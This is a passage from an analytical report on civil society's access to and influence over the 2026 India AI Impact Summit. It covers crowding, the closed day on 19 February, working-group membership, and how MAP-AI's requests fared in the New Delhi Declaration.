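Other figures suggest that repeat visits inflated the attendance total. Outlook Business' *India AI Impact Summit Extended Till February 21; Here's Why* (2026) reports that IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw cited more than 300,000 registrations during the week, and that the website had stopped accepting new ones because the venue was full. *Scaling the summit* (2026), from IIT Madras's magazine Shaastra, mentions over 500,000 "footfalls", a word that normally means entries. Alanoca and Okolo compare the 600,000 with more than 1,000 participants in Paris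 and 100 at Bletchley Park, but most of the New Delhi total must have been visitors to a trade exhibition, which Bletchley Park did not have.

Open entry had benefits. Claire Melamed of the UN Foundation told Davison that she could not walk down a hallway without meeting young Indians who were using AI to build businesses and social projects. But *Inside India's AI Impact Summit* (Nolan, 2026) describes overcrowded rooms, entry rules that kept changing and an attendee who queued for two hours after a three-hour journey. On the first day, security staff cleared out exhibitors around noon for a visit by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and the gates stayed shut until about 6 p.m. Vaishnaw apologised for that day's difficulties and blamed the size of the crowd. Many delegates told Davison that some of the best conversations were happening at private dinners in nearby hotels, where technology companies,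 development agencies and civil society mixed less. The crowding may therefore have moved the useful discussions to places that people could not enter through public registration.

The most important restriction was the closure of the venue to the public on 19 February. Panda (2026) reported in *AI Impact Expo shut to public on Feb 19* that only invited dignitaries, official delegates and accredited media could enter. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), four organisers of MAP-AI, write in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that civil society was not permitted to attend that day. The Tribune (2026) reported that delegates had already had to leave the convention area by 4.30 p.m. on 18 February because Modi was hosting a dinner for state guests and business leaders.

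S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, said the closure on 19 February was for security reasons. IANS's *India AI Expo Summit to remain closed on Feb 19* (2026) reports that around 20 heads of state were due at the inaugural session and that the government wanted to spare the public the security checks and traffic. The organisers added 21 February to make up for the closure.

This is a good reason to keep tens of thousands of exhibition visitors away from 20 national leaders, but it does not explain why chief executives were inside while organisations with official sessions and satellite events were not. The police could have vetted a few dozen representatives as easily as a few dozen executives. The extra day helped only exhibition visitors, because a rights group that wanted to question a head of government or the head of an AI company needed to be there on the 19th. Jeni Tennison, who runs Connected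 by Data, complained in Deccan Herald that the programme that day left no time for dialogue or for dissent from the views of technology executives.

### Dates, hotels and visas

The summit's dates would have made it hard for some people to attend on any day. The scholar Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser whom Alanoca and Okolo cite, noted that it coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. The organisers do not seem to have explained the dates. The two days they first planned were in the same week, so extending the summit did not cause the clash. The effect on attendance is hard to measure. Only about 5% of the participants in GNI's regional breakdown came from Southeast and East Asia, which fits Nelson's point, but distance and cost could also explain so small a share.

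The most extreme hotel prices made headlines. Bloomberg's *Hotels Hit $33,000 a Night in Delhi for India AI Summit* (2026) reported on the city's most exclusive suites, and Gupta mentions rooms at $6,000. Zee Business' *Why are hotels in Delhi charging 5 times the normal rate* is more relevant to charities and universities. It reports that four-star rooms, which usually cost 6,000 rupees a night, cost over 30,000 (about $330). Five nights at that price come to about $1,650 before the flight, so some people would have needed a travel grant like MAP-AI's to attend. Asian Hospitality's *Delhi’s Imperial charges $2,175+ a night during AI summit* reports that the hotel trade attributed the prices to a shortage of rooms, the summit and the wedding season. India's tourism minister met the hotel association to review the rates.

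Visas were probably a smaller obstacle. Under IndiaAI's *Plan Your Travel*, accredited delegates could get a free visa, and people with ordinary passports from eligible countries could apply online for a conference visa. But the free visa required a diplomatic note from the applicant's foreign ministry or another competent authority, which a campaigner on bad terms with their government might struggle to get. None of the critics discussed here reports that India refused anyone a visa, though Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* includes visa and travel support among its requests for later meetings.

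### Access at Bletchley Park and Paris

Earlier summits also held closed sessions. According to the AI Now Institute, the hosts of each one set aside the second day for private talks between governments and industry, with very few people from civil society present. The Paris summit had working groups and a steering committee that included civil society, but Hickok and colleagues judge that these had variable impact and that access to the main summit was restricted. Tennison thinks France genuinely tried to collect views from around the world, but that the wish to promote French companies and attract investment took over.

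Bletchley Park was by far the most exclusive of the three, and more than 100 experts, unions and human rights organisations signed an open letter at the time criticising its focus. But the few civil society organisations that Britain invited sat at roundtables with ministers and the heads of the largest AI companies. Tennison writes in the Deccan Herald that their influence was visible in the chair's summary, and that Bletchley Park came closest of all the summits to bringing AI's advocates face to face with their critics. Far more critics could enter the building in New Delhi, but they were kept out on the most important day.

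## Whether outside input shaped the working groups and the declaration

MeitY promised that multistakeholder working groups would co-create all of the summit's deliverables. Critics say that governments listened to civil society and then decided without it. More favorable accounts also mostly describe listening. In South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), Narayanan and Danish praise the summit as a place where leaders and policymakers could hear many kinds of stakeholders, but leaders can listen without changing the text.

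The evidence on whether outside input shaped the working groups and the declaration is indirect, and most of it comes from people who took part. IndiaAI has published the final versions but not the early drafts, which could show whose comments made a difference. Its *Key Outcomes* page has twelve documents, including the declaration, but no member lists, minutes or submissions.

### Who belonged to the groups

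MeitY seems to have picked the Indian chairs itself. IIT Madras's director publicly thanked the ministry for appointing Balaraman Ravindran to lead the Safe and Trusted AI group (IIT Madras, 2025). Debjani Ghosh, who chaired the group on economic growth and social good, came from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. She had earlier run Nasscom, India's technology industry association, and Intel's South Asian business. It is unclear how the groups chose their other members.

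Mohammed Safirulla, a director at the IndiaAI Mission, said in December 2025 that each working group brought together experts from 112 countries and international organisations. Digital India's official notice, *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Chennai*, mentions governments, international organisations and experts. "Experts" could include people from civil society, but neither description of the membership guarantees them a place.

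Ravindran was more specific in a podcast interview, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). When the interviewer referred to the diversity of stakeholders, he corrected her, saying that his group consisted only of country representatives and international organisations, with no companies. He was making a point about companies, but his description also leaves out civil society. At least one of the seven groups was therefore intergovernmental, despite what MeitY had promised. The others may have differed, since the chair of the resources group said that academic institutions and "knowledge partners" worked with his group.

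Before the Paris summit, Abhishek Singh of MeitY and the French diplomat Henri Verdier co-chaired a working group on AI governance. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* lists 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations as members. New Delhi's working groups covered far more countries, but Ravindran's apparently had no civil society members.

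The ministry was more open about its online consultations of 6 to 8 June 2025, for which it released attendee lists. The list for the civil society session has about 74 entries, but some are companies, law firms and consultancies, so the number of civil society organisations was smaller. No trade unions are listed, although the summit had a working group on jobs and skills. The list does not show whom the ministry invited, and some unions may have declined or never seen the invitation.

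### The timetable from November to February

The working groups had only about three months. They started meeting online in November 2025 and held one-day meetings in Indian cities in January. Notices from NeGD, the government's National e-Governance Division, list meetings in Guwahati on 5 January and Mumbai on 8 January. Chennai followed on 10 January and Lucknow on 12 January. Digital India's *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Hyderabad* gives the date as 16 January, and its *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Bengaluru* gives 20 January. The results were ready by 18 February, and NeGD's *India's vision for responsible innovation is guiding light for Global AI journey* reports that the summit's third day opened with a discussion of them.

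The January meetings drew a wider range of people than the working groups did. The Hans India's *IndiaAI, MeitY, IITH host working group meeting on inclusion for social empowerment* reports that senior policymakers, academic leaders, industry experts, researchers, startups and students attended the Hyderabad meeting. That sounds more like a conference than a drafting session. The newspaper doesn't list civil society, which is odd for a meeting about inclusion, though some of the researchers may have come from non-profits.

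People who did not attend a meeting could use the groups' web forms, but the form on IndiaAI's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* page accepts only 2,000 characters (roughly 300 words). That is enough to make and justify one proposal, but not to reword a whole document.

The same page lists varied pre-summit events related to the group's work, including a coding workshop for military doctors in Pune, a forum on AI in film, and a closed discussion among about 20 "influential leaders" at the Tony Blair Institute in London. A series of roundtables on jobs, run by the technology investor Prosus, was due to continue until 31 January and end in a white paper, but the group's only scheduled in-person meeting had taken place in Lucknow on 12 January. Other pre-summit events went on until 10 February, so their recommendations could have reached the groups only in the last few weeks,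 when the groups had probably already made their main choices.

IT for Change took part in consultations held by the chairs of three working groups: Human Capital; Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency; and Democratizing AI Resources. This is the clearest evidence that a critical civil society organisation could speak to the people running the groups, though IT for Change does not claim that any text changed as a result.

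### How the Safe and Trusted AI group worked

Ravindran's group is the easiest to follow because he has talked about it at length. His co-chairs came from Brazil and Japan. He heads the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), whose *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* gives the programme for 11 December, the second day of the group's Chennai conclave. The organisers held separate sessions for the public and the members. In the morning, a public panel discussed an "AI Safety Commons" while about 20 people discussed governance guidelines behind closed doors in another hall. After lunch, the public session covered governance guidelines and the closed session covered the AI Safety Commons.

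The provisional programme names eleven panellists. Six came from companies or an industry body, including Microsoft, Anthropic and Infosys. Two came from the kind of organisation MAP-AI wanted to involve: Jhalak Kakkar of the Centre for Communication Governance, one of MAP-AI's two partners, and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group. The programme does not name the participants in the closed discussions.

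Both of the group's eventual results were already on the agenda that day in Chennai. The proposed repository of safety tools became the Trusted AI Commons, and the discussion of governance guidelines led to a guidance note on AI governance. Outsiders could still influence the contents, but what the group would produce had already been decided.

Ravindran's account of the drafting fits this. His side wrote a base document that borrowed principles from India's own AI governance guidelines, which a committee he chaired had drafted. The members then held several rounds of discussion. He recalls debates with his co-chairs about mechanisms and wording, but no disagreement about substance. He also says the guidance note included a lot of input from Global South stakeholders, and that AI companies did not create it. He does not identify the stakeholders or say what they changed.

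Companies had input without being members. Ravindran says that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA all supported the idea of the Commons when the organisers proposed it to them. So civil society's absence from the membership does not prove that it had no influence, but Ravindran gives no similar example of the organisers consulting a rights group. He also says that research institutes and civil society organisations set up their own Global South Research Network for Trustworthy AI and launched it at the summit with IndiaAI's approval, and he calls it an unofficial deliverable.

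The Commons is a modest project. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes it as an open repository of tests, benchmarks and auditing tools, with a small secretariat in India and a steering group that meets twice a year. By February, 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed it, but the United States had not. According to Ravindran, the project did not get enough money to develop its own tools and will begin by collecting those made by others.

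Singh and colleagues point out that the working group proposed an AI *Safety* Commons, but the word "safety" does not appear in the declaration, compared with 15 times in the Bletchley text and six in the Paris one. The group was called Safe and Trusted AI, and the matching part of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Ravindran was content with an emphasis on trust, so this need not have been a defeat for him. But if a word in an official group's own title could be dropped, a phrase that a charity submitted through a web form would have been much easier to drop.

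### Five requests from MAP-AI

MAP-AI put its requests in writing, so they can be checked against the results. *Insights Document*, by Mago and Tewari, summarises the outcomes of the project's pre-summit meetings, arranged mostly by the summit's themes. The table compares five of the requests with the working groups' results and with the declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

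| Request | Working groups' results | New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Share AI safety tools widely | Yes, through the Trusted AI Commons | Yes, governments recognise the Commons |
| Set up databases of AI incidents | Unclear; the guidance note draws on Indian guidelines that favour incident reporting | No |
| Give data-labelling workers fair pay and social protection | Nearest match is a playbook on helping workers through AI-related change | No, the text covers skills and training |
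| Invest in underrepresented languages | Partly, in the aims of an alliance on inclusion | No |
| Widen access to connectivity and electricity as well as to models | Related work on AI resources and infrastructure | Connectivity yes, electricity no |

The match on safety tools is weak evidence that MAP-AI influenced the working group, because the Commons was already on the conclave's agenda in December, when MAP-AI was still finishing its series of meetings. Kakkar, who was on the conclave's programme, also helped edit the Insights Document. MAP-AI may have encouraged the idea, taken it from the group, or agreed with it independently.

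Incident databases have the same problem. CeRAI's *AI Incident Reporting* contains a full framework for an Indian database, including a reporting form, and Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* reports that the government planned a central database. So even if the guidance note had repeated MAP-AI's request word for word, Ravindran would not have needed MAP-AI to suggest the idea.

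The absences are also hard to interpret. The declaration's Human Capital section covers AI literacy, vocational training and reskilling, but not pay or working conditions. The group may never have considered data labellers, or it may have discussed them and failed to agree. Another possible explanation is India's domestic policy. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), the government is building a network of 570 labs in smaller cities to train people in data annotation and curation. MAP-AI describes data labellers as badly protected gig workers, while the government treats their work as a skill to teach, and a group with an Indian chair was more likely to start from the government's view.

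The issue of languages got further. The Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, which came out of the inclusion group's theme, aims to widen participation across languages, abilities, genders and cultures. As with "safety", the detail did not reach the declaration, in which governments only take note of an unnamed "voluntary and collaborative platform" for sharing knowledge about AI and social empowerment.

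The declaration also omits both funds that the Cairo roundtable had requested. But António Guterres, who had proposed a global AI fund to the General Assembly in 2025, could not get it into the text either, so the roundtable's failure is weak evidence of whether the organisers ignored outsiders. Governments probably did not want to pay for a fund, regardless of who proposed it.

In these examples, ideas did well when they were technical, cheap and already familiar to the Indian organisers. Requests that would have cost money or given someone a claim against an employer did badly. This is a small sample chosen from one project's list, and it cannot show influence directly. Direct evidence would be a request that was new to the organisers when they received it and then appeared in a later draft, but nobody has published such a case.

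### The "participation paradox"

Hickok and colleagues, who work for the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance, accept that India made room for civil society, but object that organisers granted this room without negotiating it and so could also decide its limits. They call the result a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but largely keep it out of setting the agenda and making decisions. They cite the closure of the venue on 19 February as their example.

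They blame the way the summits are run more than anyone's bad faith. The summits have no permanent secretariat, no settled way to choose hosts and no procedure for turning comments into text. Each host improvises, and outside groups find out late what they can join. Nobody checks whether governments and companies kept the promises they made at the previous summit, so a group that won a commitment would have no official way to follow it up.

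The declaration supports the complaint. Governments endorse "multistakeholder" work in the preamble and the conclusion, but the text does not mention civil society or human rights.

A diplomat could reply that governments negotiate declarations because they have to answer for them, and that the Global Network Initiative is unelected. Adding more parties also takes time. The Paris governance group, with its 17 companies and civil society organisations, met for seven months. More parties could also mean fewer signatures. Ravindran thinks that almost none of the countries behind his guidance note would have supported it if it had been prescriptive. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the White House official Michael Kratsios repeated in New Delhi that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI, yet the US signed the declaration. It seems unlikely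 that it would have signed a text with the rights language that civil society wanted.

This is a good argument against giving civil society a veto, but Hickok and colleagues mostly ask for less. Governments can keep the final decision and still publish the comments they receive and explain which they accepted. The warning about weak texts is also less persuasive after New Delhi, where governments agreed to voluntary and non-binding measures anyway. MeitY had promised co-creation, so it is fair to judge the process by that standard even if ordinary diplomacy has a lower one.

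### Proposals for Geneva, and what followed

Soon after the summit, the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance published proposals to improve participation in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 and the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Several would make access easier, such as holding consultations at conferences that Global Majority groups already attend. Others would give outsiders more power, such as letting them help draft agendas and outcomes through steering committees or advisory groups. The two organisations also recommended that organisers review old commitments before announcing new ones.

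The most useful proposal, and one of the cheapest to implement, is a public record containing a timetable, all written submissions, and summaries of how they affected the final decisions. With such a record for New Delhi, readers could have traced whether MAP-AI's five requests had any effect instead of guessing.

The UN Dialogue met some of the listed proposals from the start. The General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 provides for open and transparent discussions involving governments and "all relevant stakeholders". It also set the timing of the first two meetings in advance, which gives outside groups the predictable calendar that the AI summits lack. But the resolution came six months before the proposals, so this is another match that does not show they had influence. It is unclear whether the organisers of the July meeting adopted the more demanding proposals, especially publishing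 an account of what they did with submissions.

Plans for the 2027 summit are less settled. Switzerland was confirmed as host only in New Delhi. The United Arab Emirates had announced that it would co-host in 2027 and host in 2028, but this was still unconfirmed when Hickok and colleagues wrote in March 2026. There is no sign yet that the Swiss organisers have committed to any of the proposals. Ravindran said in June that he wanted the Geneva summit to keep the focus on the Global South and put more resources behind its results. He added that many people he had talked to since February had still not fully grasped that the South's problems with AI would be different.
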